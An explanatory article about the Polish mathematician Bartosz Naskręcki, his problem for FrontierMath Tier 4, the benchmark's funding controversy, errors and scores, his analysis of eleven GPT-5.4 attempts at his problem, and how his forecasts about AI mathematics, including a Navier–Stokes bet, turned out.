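# Bartosz Naskręcki on AI progress in research mathematics and FrontierMath

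## Naskręcki's background and his work on the FrontierMath benchmark

Bartosz Naskręcki is a Polish mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań. In 2025 he wrote one of the 50 research-level problems that make up Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of how well AI models do mathematics. He has since become a regular commentator on AI in the Polish press.

Naskręcki works in arithmetic geometry, which studies whole-number and fractional solutions to polynomial equations through the curves and surfaces those equations define. The standard example is an elliptic curve such as y² = x³ − 2, where a line through two fractional solutions usually leads to a third. The rank of such a curve is, roughly, the number of independent solutions from which this construction produces the rest. Naskręcki wrote his doctorate on ranks under Wojciech Gajda and finished it in May 2014. In his CV he lists periods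 in Bayreuth, Bristol and Warsaw alongside the Poznań post, which he has held since October 2014.

He was vice-dean of his university's Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science by July 2025, according to an article from the university published by Research in Poland (2025). He is also a researcher at the Centre for Credible AI, which Warsaw University of Technology opened in June 2025 to work on AI systems that people can verify and control. The Centre lists his subjects as generative models, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and formal methods in mathematics and programming.

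### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The benchmark has several hundred unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote for it, each with an answer that a computer can check.

vEnhance (2024), in *FrontierMath*, explained the format by comparing it with the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the blogger has graded proofs. A good olympiad problem needs a new idea, little calculation and no specialist knowledge. FrontierMath's authors kept the demand for a new idea and dropped the other two, because a model can run code and has absorbed much of the literature in training. That freedom also solves a grading problem. Olympiad answers are often easy to guess and hard to prove, so somebody has to read the proofs. If the answer comes only at the end of a heavy computation, and setting up the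 computation takes insight, the answer alone is decent evidence that the solver had the insight. The organisers were, in vEnhance's words, "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems whose answer a solver could extrapolate from small cases.

An early forum post, *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, questioned whether an answer without a proof is enough. It argued that contests with numerical answers require rather different skills from proof-based contests and from a mathematician's job. Its main example was an American school contest, so it is weak evidence about research-level problems, but the concern about the benchmark has persisted.

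In a test run, the model can reason in text and run Python code. It submits its answer as a short Python function that returns the required object, often an integer. A correct answer earns one point, and anything else earns nothing, however good the reasoning. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives a hard limit of one million tokens (the word fragments in which the model reads and writes), and once the model has used 660,000, it must submit its answer in its next message. Each piece of code may run for up to 30 seconds. Epoch raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, after models kept running into the old one. In Science in Poland's interview *Polish mathematician reveals secrets behind AI test that no human could pass*, Naskręcki also mentioned a time limit of about three hours per problem.

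The problems fall into four tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch published ten problems from the lower tiers and two from Tier 4 as samples, and it scores models on the remaining 290 and 48.

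Epoch AI once had eight teams of people compete on a selection of FrontierMath problems. Epoch's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts their performance at roughly 20–30%, or about 35% counting a problem as solved if any team got it right. These figures are only a rough guide because the selection had a different mix of difficulty from the full set, and they do not apply to Tier 4.

### The making of Tier 4

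Epoch invited mathematicians to write harder problems and brought 30 of them to Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025 to finish the set. Naskręcki was the only Pole among them. According to Epoch AI's page for the *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, the aim was to produce research-level problems "resistant to foreseeable AI". Five judges each covered one field, including Ken Ono for number theory and Ravi Vakil for algebraic geometry, the two fields closest to Naskręcki's own.

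The participants worked in groups by topic. They tested their drafts on advanced models in incognito mode, presumably to keep the problems out of training data, and reworked any that a model solved too easily. Naskręcki told Science in Poland that they discarded many proposals. They were trying to write problems that o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, could not solve, and it performed better than they had expected. Ono told Scientific American that colleagues had "literally said these models are approaching mathematical genius". Math Scholar's *New AI stuns mathematicians with its problem-solving skill* also describes a group that struggled to write problems o4-mini could not solve.

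The authors discarded or made harder any problem that the models of May 2025 could solve, so those models were almost certain to score low. The early Tier 4 scores are a baseline that the authors set low on purpose, and they are weak evidence of how much research mathematics AI could do at the time.

The public knows only the outline of Naskręcki's own problem, since it is one of the 48 that Epoch keeps private. His instructions were to design something completely new, with no solution online and a very large number as the answer, so that a model could not reach it by chance. He wrote up the research for Epoch rather than for a journal, and called it "my buried scientific work". The solution takes 13 dense pages. He thinks that even a mathematician with a PhD would need at least a month to devise an approach, and that nobody alive could solve all 50 problems in the set.

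The month is the author's own estimate, and no one has timed a human on the problem. It is consistent with Epoch's remark that Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks. The answer is too large to guess by luck, but a solver could still reach the right integer by a shorter method than the author's, or by one with an unproved step.

### The o3 score and OpenAI's access

The first high score on FrontierMath came in December 2024, before Tier 4 existed, when OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of the problems. Most systems at the time solved less than 2%. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch published its own result for the model, about 10%, on 18 April 2025.

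Epoch offered three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts), let the model compute for longer, or tested it on a different selection of problems, since OpenAI had an early set of 180 and Epoch a later set of 290. Longer computing surely played some part. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, spoke on the launch livestream of "aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in the trade-press article *Nobody's Perfect*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The two numbers are therefore compatible, as the one in the headlines was the upper end of a range.

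A second reason for suspicion had emerged in January 2025, when it came out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) called this "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems. It could see their statements and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would withhold. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and got it only around the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI had also commissioned the harder set that became Tier 4, and Epoch promised to tell its future contributors about funding and access before they took part.

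The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test on held-out problems, whose statements or solutions Epoch has kept from OpenAI. Tier 4 has 20 held-out problems, with both statement and solution withheld, and 28 problems that OpenAI can see in full.

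### Tier 4 scores on the first version

When Naskręcki gave his interview, AI systems had together solved four of the 50 Tier 4 problems, and new records followed quickly. His university's article gave o4-mini's score as 6.3% of 350 problems. This must be a mistake, because 6.3% is three of the 48 private Tier 4 problems.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score, version 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 13% |
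| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 38% |

With 48 problems, each one is worth about two percentage points, so small leads are not meaningful. GPT-5 Pro beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, which Epoch AI described in *FrontierMath Tier 4* as not statistically significant. When Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro a second time, it again solved six problems, but not the same six. Testing conditions also varied. Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, where GPT-5 Pro could search the web, and the larger token budget was introduced between the runs of those two models. The rise from 13% to 38% in about five months is still far too large for any of this to explain.

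A single run also understates what a model can sometimes do. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* therefore also reports a pass@10 score, the share of problems a model solves at least once in ten independent tries. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scored 38%, the same as the more expensive Pro version scored in a single run, and one of the ten runs produced the first correct answer to Naskręcki's problem. By then, models had solved 20 of the 48 problems at least once across all runs.

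If OpenAI's models scored well because OpenAI had seen some of the solutions, they should do worse on the held-out problems. On Tier 4 they did better. GPT-5.2 Pro solved ten of the 20 held-out problems and five of the other 28, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported "no evidence of over-fitting". GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the held-out Tier 4 problems and 25% of the others. On Tiers 1 to 3, it solved 42% of the held-out problems and 52% of the others. Epoch found neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro statistically significant.

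This check assumes that the held-out problems are as hard as the rest, but the Tier 4 figures suggest that they are easier. If so, a modest advantage on the other 28 could go unnoticed. Better evidence came in June 2026, when a model from Anthropic, which had no access to the private problems, had the top score.

### Errors and the second version

That score belongs to a different version of the test. In January 2026 Epoch found that its grading program had mishandled one Tier 4 problem and that the statement of another contained a mistake, and it adjusted several models' scores. On 11 May it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. After people checked the flagged problems, the final count was higher.

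Version 2, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. This left 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4.

An error rate like that affects the old scores, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no point if the recorded answer is wrong. Only 31 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems passed the review unchanged, so if most of the errors spoiled the grading, a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored not much above 60% on version 1. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% is better compared with that possible ceiling than with 100%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, from the GPT-5 period, estimated that the models then available would solve less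 than 70% of the whole benchmark even with unlimited repeated runs. Errors in the answer key probably lowered both figures.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported at the launch of version 2 that the rankings stayed similar and all scores rose. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The difference between the 38% in March and the 88% in June does not measure three months of progress, because the models and the problems both changed.

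In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6% for the company's new model, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model's score matches 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that remain private. If OpenAI still has access to no more than 28 of those problems, at least 13 were held out, and the model missed at most one of the held-out problems. OpenAI called the benchmark saturated, meaning that models now answer most of the problems correctly and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Naskręcki had predicted that it would last two to three years.

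### Unsolved problems

Epoch had already begun to build tests that nobody could have the answers to. The first, FrontierMath: Open Problems, is a collection of unsolved problems that Epoch expanded to 50 in July 2026. Each solution would be hard to find but easy to check, and Epoch writes a separate checking program for each problem. One problem is to find elliptic curves of large rank, the subject of Naskręcki's thesis. Epoch owns the collection outright and has support from Schmidt Sciences, but OpenAI has bought access to the checking programs.

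Open Problems tests whether a model can find what no mathematician has found, which Tier 4 cannot test. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the problems, on hypergraphs, according to *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*. In July Epoch dropped that problem as not notable enough in hindsight, and dropped two more because their checking programs might miss correct solutions. Credit has also been hard to assign. When a team of people working with AI settled a question about the Mathieu group M23, one of them said that no sharp line could separate the human reasoning from the machine's. Epoch first credited the result to humans, and in September it introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases.

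The second test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), requires proofs of 68 conjectures taken from the hundreds of questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left open. Erdős problems vary in fame and difficulty, and some that AI solved early on had merely been forgotten. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the catalogue of them, therefore chose only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

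A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs in which a computer can check every step. This checking, called formal verification, needs no human reader or answer key. It removes a weakness of Tier 4, where the only evidence is a correct integer. Someone still has to translate the conjecture into Lean correctly.

Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Claude Fable 5, which scored 88% on Tier 4, and the other three models settled none. The budget was not small by Tier 4 standards, since a million tokens cost at most $50 at GPT-6 Astra's list prices.

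The 3% is a strict count. With more money and more tries, the same model settled five conjectures, at a total cost of over $220,000. One of the extra three, from 1931, is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as the powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, some such set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The 3% excludes this result because the disproof cost $405.

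Writing a proof in Lean also takes work that has little to do with finding the argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI result on another Erdős problem, whose proof took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was so long mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. A model may therefore have the right argument and still score nothing. The benchmark also doesn't test finding good questions, which Adamczewski and Bloom regard as the harder part of much research.

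The first results are already out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people or machines as of 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

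## How models handled single problems, including Naskręcki's own

A mathematician who reads a model's solution can judge whether the argument holds and where it goes wrong, which can't be determined from a FrontierMath score. Naskręcki has done this publicly twice. In 2025 he reviewed Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, and in March 2026 he examined how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved the problem he wrote for FrontierMath's Tier 4.

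### The Grok 4 review

xAI paid Epoch for the review, and Epoch kept editorial control. Epoch hired Naskręcki and Greta Panova, a specialist in algebraic combinatorics, to use the model and give their impressions. Both already had extensive experience with other models. They worked with the standard Grok 4 because Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies in parallel and compares their output, took unpredictably long to answer.

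Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* describes three tasks Naskręcki gave the model. First, he asked it to explain how to compute the étale cohomology of curves. Cohomology attaches algebraic data to a shape, such as a record of its holes, and the étale version also works for curves over finite number systems. Grok 4 drew all the relevant steps from the literature, and he thought the result would be a great starting point for a new researcher. Second, he asked for the Čech cohomology of a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which is computed by covering the surface with overlapping patches and tracking the overlaps. Grok 4 looked up material on the web and eventually pieced the computation together. Third, he asked it to organise the literature on computing the Mordell-Weil group of an elliptic curve over a function field. The curve's solutions form this group, and its rank is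 the quantity Naskręcki studied in his thesis, except that here the coefficients are fractions of polynomials instead of ordinary numbers.

The methods for these tasks are already in print, and search impressed Naskręcki most. Grok 4 included much more relevant literature than Gemini 2.5 Pro or o4-mini-high (o4-mini at its highest reasoning setting), and he said it might become his "go-to model for first search in the field". He also liked that it tried out ideas in small Python scripts.

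Grok 4's proofs were much weaker. It tended to give very short answers, and when Naskręcki pressed it for a justification, the reasoning was often "full of gaps". It could also produce convincing but wrong proofs, which can mislead a working mathematician for a long time. On very difficult problems it started searches in many directions with "no clear policy or strategizing", and he wanted a way to step in and guide it. Panova had similar complaints. On a problem from her own research, the model found obscure formulas that experts might not know, then miscalculated the final answer.

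These two people chose their own tasks and knew which model they were using, so their impressions are weak evidence of how often Grok 4 fails, but Epoch's own tests are consistent with them. One test was a contest problem about finding where the parabola y = x² − 4 meets a copy of itself rotated by 60° about the origin, in the lower right quarter of the plane. Grok 4, like every other leading model, worked out the equation of the rotated curve, substituted one equation into the other and solved an equation of degree four. That method is valid, but a shorter one uses the parabola's symmetry in the y-axis. Because of this symmetry, rotating the parabola by 60° has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. The reflection leaves points on that line where they are, so the crossing point is where the original parabola meets the line, which gives the quadratic equation x² + √3x − 4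 = 0.

Another of Epoch's tests shows the risk of grading by answers alone. In a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a snail must cross a large grid with hidden monsters, and the question is how many attempts it needs to be certain of getting across. The answer is three, a number small enough to reach easily with a bad argument. Grok 4 gave that answer several times in ten tries, but with a strategy that fails for some arrangements of the monsters.

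### o4-mini as an assistant, and other authors' verdicts

Naskręcki had a higher opinion of reasoning models as tools. In *Reasoning with AI*, slides for a talk, Naskręcki (2025) wrote that o4-mini was "already doing very well in generating solutions from the latest math". He compared the new reasoning models to an assistant with very specialised qualifications, useful for building mathematics, comparing articles and discussing ideas. He also listed things models could not yet do, such as combining two completely separate areas of mathematics or finding a meaningful generalisation. He thought most of the hypotheses they proposed were quite limited. Epoch had said in the Grok 4 review that it had no means of measuring these same abilities, so his view of them came from experience, not from a test.

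Other Tier 4 authors have read models' solutions to their own problems. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* quotes Jonathan Novak as saying that the model's approach was "identical to what I had in mind". After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. Ken Ono reviewed a solution to his problem favourably on the whole, but thought the written explanation lacked some rigour. Jay Pantone judged the solutions to his two problems valid, but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

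Models can also find shortcuts in existing papers. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI reported from a preliminary analysis that the model seemed to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint. When authors estimate that a problem would take weeks, they are estimating the time needed for the approach they have in mind.

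According to Epoch AI, one author whose problem was still unsolved in January 2026 thought that models failed because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. He had come across the same assumption in his own research, and learned that the truth was more subtle only when he tried to prove it.

### GPT-5.4 and "move 37"

In the same round of tests, one of Epoch's ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem. On 5 March 2026 he wrote on X, "It finally happened-my personal move 37 or more." In the post, which NDTV reproduced, he called the solution "very nice, clean" and almost human. He had felt it coming while testing new models over the previous weeks, but still found it eerie. He also wrote that he had gained a tool that understood his idea "on par with the top experts in the field".

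Move 37 was the 37th move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played in the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It looked like a mistake to many who were watching, but it turned out to be strong, and professionals later studied it for what it taught them about Go. The comparison fits only in part, because Naskręcki already knew the answer that GPT-5.4 found, though part of the route seems to have surprised him. Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, an enthusiastic article on the investor Garry Tan's site, quotes him on "one very nice summation trick" that let the model avoid the most advanced machinery. He regarded this as legitimate mathematics, not a hack.

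Several press accounts got the history of the problem wrong. NDTV wrote that it took nearly 20 years to design. Naskręcki called it "a task one has curated for about 20 years", but he wrote it for Epoch, which had asked for something completely new. He told Science in Poland that he had put into it the expert knowledge from "all my years of study and work", so the 20 years must be the age of the ideas behind the problem. Despite its headline, Garry's List reports that he proved the underlying result about eight years earlier, in a paper he never published, and then made it harder for the benchmark.

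Epoch did not say whether OpenAI could see the solution to this problem, but a model that had memorised the answer would hardly have failed ten times out of eleven. Epoch later corrected or removed some Tier 4 problems without naming them in its change log. The answer to this one is probably right, though, if its author and the model arrived separately at the same very large integer.

### The eleven attempts

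Naskręcki then published an analysis of eleven runs, presumably the ten extra ones and the model's ordinary run. He produced it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from Epoch's reports on the solutions, and Epoch approved it for release. It contains no mathematical details because the problem was still in use. Naskręcki, in *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, reveals only that the problem asks for the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects, and that his solution has seven steps:

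1. Find a relevant structure of lower dimension.
2. Compute a key numerical invariant of the objects, a number that does not depend on how one describes them.
3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class.
4. Derive explicit auxiliary objects from them.
5. Express the count in terms of the auxiliary objects.
6. Work out which subsets satisfy the problem's constraints.
7. Use a symmetry to simplify the final calculation, a step he calls global cancellation.

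The sum of all whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,001 is a simple example of the kind of cancellation in step 7. Every number except 1,001 cancels against its negative, so the sum is 1,001.

Naskręcki gave each run one point for every step it found in full and half a point for every step found in part. The last column of the table shows the scores calculated this way from his own record of the steps.

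| Run | Submission | Steps found in full | Steps found in part | Score he printed | Score by his rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Guess, 6.8% too high | None | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Zero | None | 1, 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | Zero | 2 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Code, wrong | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | Code, wrong | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | Code, wrong | 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
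| 7 | Code, wrong | 1, 2, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 8 | Guess, 6.5% too high | None | 1, 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | Code, wrong | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 3, 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 10 | Guess, 6.4% too high | None | 1, 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | Code, correct | All | None | 7 | 7 |

All eleven runs began in much the same way, by finding some algebraic structure, computing small cases by brute force and working out how two natural ways of counting the solutions are related. This took 20–30% of their tokens, and then they diverged.

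Three runs guessed the answer by extrapolating from small cases, and all three were between 6.4% and 6.8% too high. Naskręcki suspects a shared error in estimating how many cases satisfy the constraints. Extrapolation evidently doesn't work on his problem, though it sometimes does on others. On a variant of a public FrontierMath sample problem, computing small cases and guessing the pattern was the only way Deep Think could find the formula it needed without looking it up. The two runs that answered zero on Naskręcki's problem made a different mistake. One component of the answer does vanish, but they wrongly inferred that no case satisfied the constraints.

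Each of the other six runs submitted a program meant to compute the answer, and one program was right. Naskręcki says the closest wrong answer, a guess made by crude extrapolation, was off by 6.4%. If his comparison includes the programs, the five wrong ones were off by more than that, even though those runs had found far more of the solution. One wrong step near the end of an exact computation can make the result very inaccurate.

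### The last-mile problem

Naskręcki calls this pattern the last-mile problem. He means that the model can produce the right conjectures and the outline of the right algorithm but cannot reliably turn them into a complete and correct computation. He suggests letting the model check its work by running code, or giving it access to earlier successful attempts.

The name suits runs 7 and 9 best. Runs 2, 8 and 10 never got past a partial version of the first two steps, and run 1 added only part of the third. Even pooled, the ten failed runs contained full versions of only steps 1, 2, 4 and 6, not 3, 5 or 7, so the failures came from missing ideas as well as from an inability to combine them. Step 7 was the rarest. Apart from the successful run, only run 3 found any of it, and run 3 gave zero as its answer. A model that tends to use long calculation instead of symmetry, as Epoch had found on the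 parabola problem, could be expected to struggle with that step.

The step record needs some caution, because Naskręcki described it on X as "a semi-automatic summary" and outsiders cannot check it against the private transcripts. The full marks for run 11 are also a little odd, since he remarked that it avoided the most advanced machinery. It may have reached each step by simpler means, or the scoring may have been generous to a run known to be right.

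Some of his arithmetic is wrong. By his own scoring rule, all ten failed runs should have higher scores than he printed, with a mean of 2.9 out of seven instead of 2.2. He also left runs out of two averages. His mean of 3.4 for the runs that submitted code omits the correct run, and his mean of 0.6 for the other runs omits run 3. Including them raises the means of his printed scores to 4.0 and 1.0. He used the two faulty means to conclude that runs with code scored 5.7 times as high as the rest. With the scores corrected and every run included, the means are 4.7 and 1.6, and the ratio is about three.

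That is still a large difference, but its cause is uncertain. Naskręcki thinks that writing code forces a model to reason more rigorously. It is equally possible that models write code when they have already worked out the structure, and guess when they haven't. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to require code in some runs and forbid it in others.

He also concludes that exploring strategies in depth works better than trying many, but his own figures do not support this. The runs he describes as exploring many strategies superficially used fewer strategies, on average, than the runs he describes as deep. None of these mistakes affects the main result, one correct answer in eleven, because it did not depend on his scoring of the steps.

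### One success in eleven

One success in eleven runs is a rate of 9%. With so few runs, an exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate goes from about 0.2% to 41%. Even 9% may be an overestimate, since the problem attracted attention only because a run had solved it. Epoch ran the model on 48 problems, and a model that tries many problems with a low chance of success on each will solve a few by luck.

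Suppose the true success rate is one in 11. The chance that ten tries all fail is (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%, so at least one succeeds about 61% of the time. A pass@10 score counts the problem as solved if any of the ten tries succeeds, although a user who asks once has a 10 in 11 chance of getting a wrong answer. The user would need 32 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The user would then have to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. Epoch could do so at once because it had the answer on file. An unsolved problem has no known answer to check against, and a vote among the runs would not help when only one is right. The model's confidence did not help either. Naskręcki found that the model expressed significant uncertainty in every run, and in the correct one it called its answer "our best guess".

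He attributes this partly to the model's inability to run its program on the actual problem within the session. That is puzzling for the correct run, because Epoch AI set the same time limit for test programs as for the final program, so a program that passed grading should also have finished in a test. Perhaps the model had used up its tokens in that run and had to submit before it could test the program.

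One success can be enough to show that a model is able to solve a problem. GPT-5.4's answer was too large to guess by luck, and Naskręcki read the solution and called it good mathematics, so the model could solve the whole problem at least occasionally. It did not do so reliably, and it was not the only unreliable model. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 Pro had two runs on Tier 4 in 2025, under somewhat different conditions, and only four problems were solved in both.

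Naskręcki drew much the same distinction in a second post on X, which Garry's List reproduces. He wrote that the single success showed him "how fragile the reasoning of LLMs still is", and he considered it to be at the frontier of current progress, not something the model could do in every run. He added that, in his experience, such "early birds" signal a radical change in quality in the models that follow. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra missed only one of the private Tier 4 problems. If his is still among them, the model very probably solved it.

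## Naskręcki's forecasts and what happened

Naskręcki made most of his public forecasts in the summer of 2025, soon after the Berkeley meeting, when models could solve only a handful of Tier 4 problems. They appeared in an article from his university and in an interview with PAP, the Polish press agency that runs Science in Poland. At about the same time, he made a private bet on the Navier–Stokes problem. He described the bet in the press a year later, after he had won.

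### The calculator remark

In the university's article of 29 July 2025, which Research in Poland published, Naskręcki said that AI was "still like a very advanced calculator". He said it could perform complex calculations, "but it does not understand deep mathematics". He added that the skills of Polish mathematicians "cannot be replaced by machines".

He offered the low Tier 4 scores as evidence for this, but that baseline was low by design. There is also no agreed test of mathematical understanding, so the clearest evidence against the remark is his own change of mind. In March 2026 he said GPT-5.4 understood his idea as well as the top experts did. In September, in the interview *Dr Naskręcki* (2026) in Nauka w Polsce (the Polish edition of Science in Poland), he called AI a tool that is catching up with people in thinking, which they had believed made them unique in the universe.

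### When models would saturate Tier 4

PAP published its interview with Naskręcki in August 2025, and Polskie Radio's *Polish mathematician helps craft ultra-hard exam to test AI’s limits* (2025) reported the main points on 21 August. "In just two to three years, the AI will saturate this benchmark," he said.

That puts saturation between August 2027 and August 2028. Naskręcki was right that the benchmark would not last, but his forecast failed because models saturated Tier 4 well before then. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% ten months after the interview, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every problem three months later, in less than half the time he allowed.

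Other forecasts were much further off. According to the university's article, the Fields medallist Terence Tao expected AI to be unable to solve the problems for many years, and Igor Pak of UCLA thought some might take it up to 50. New benchmarks are now less and less likely to last even a year, according to SciLogs' *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*.

Naskręcki added to his forecast that once models saturated Tier 4, "we can say that we have a model that is a truly good mathematician", as Science in Poland quoted him. Polskie Radio paraphrased this more weakly as "reasonably capable mathematical reasoners". The weaker claim has held up well, but whether the stronger one has depends on the test. Claude Fable 5 settled none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős within the benchmark's limits. Yet on 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic,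 announced that the same model had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question, open since 1939, about when one polynomial map can undo another. Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified the result by the next morning.

### The Navier–Stokes bet

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem about them is to determine whether their solutions always stay smooth, or whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or blowup.

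OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026. Five days later PAP asked Naskręcki whether he had expected it so soon. He replied that a year earlier he had bet colleagues that the problem would be solved around July 2026. "I won the bet," he said, though he was surprised that it had really happened.

OpenAI's system found its proof on 5 September, so his bet was right only if "around July" is read loosely. His own account is also the only evidence of the terms, and people tend to tell journalists about the bets they win, so this is weaker evidence of foresight than a published forecast. The bet was still risky. As late as 11 June, Howlett (2026), in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, reported new results that cast doubt on AI's promise for the problem and suggested "a more human path forward".

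The bet is hard to reconcile with his public forecasts. He told PAP that Tier 4, whose answers its authors already knew, would not be solved until 2027 or 2028, but he bet his colleagues that one of the most famous open problems in mathematics would be solved a year or more before that. If a model had to do both alone, one would expect it to solve Tier 4 first.

He was most likely thinking of people and models working together, whereas Tier 4 tests a model by itself. As he described the bet, it required only that the problem be solved, so a solution by a mathematician using AI tools would have counted. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was already trying this. Scientific American reports that he began working on the problem with Alpöge and several language models about a year before the announcement. Navier–Stokes also looked more open to computation than most great problems, since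 the main method was to search for a singularity by computer and then prove that it existed. Someone who thought AI was brilliant at combining existing knowledge could bet on that problem and still expect the Riemann hypothesis to need something more. The calculator remark is harder to reconcile with the bet, because if he has the date right, he expected more of AI in private than he was telling the Polish public.

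### How the Navier–Stokes problem fell

The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them would settle it. In versions A and B, solutions stay smooth, and in C and D, they can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its system proved C and D. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. The hard part was making the enormous terms in the equations cancel exactly enough to keep the force smooth.

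The answer to the prize question is therefore no, because smooth solutions do not always exist. Versions A and B concern fluids with no outside force, and the proof does not show whether solutions can break down in those cases too.

OpenAI launched the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of AI agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. First, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Staff then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed the most useful insights between groups. The successful group of about 10,000 agents reached its proof about 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another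 17 hours to put it into Lean.

Naskręcki was at an economic forum in Karpacz when the news came, and he called it an "absolute breakthrough" in Nauka w Polsce's *Karpacz/ Ekspert o rozwiązaniu problemu Naviera-Stokesa* (2026). A few days later he compared the effort to the Moon landing. He gave the correct numbers of agents and hours, but his figure of $15 million "for the training alone" is probably a mix-up. The programmer Simon Willison had calculated $15 million as the cost of running the model, not training it, based on GPT-6 Astra's public prices and the roughly 300 billion output tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried. About 130 billion of those tokens were used on Navier–Stokes, which comes to $6.5 million at the same rate, in line with the estimate of several million dollars that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck gave to Quanta Magazine.

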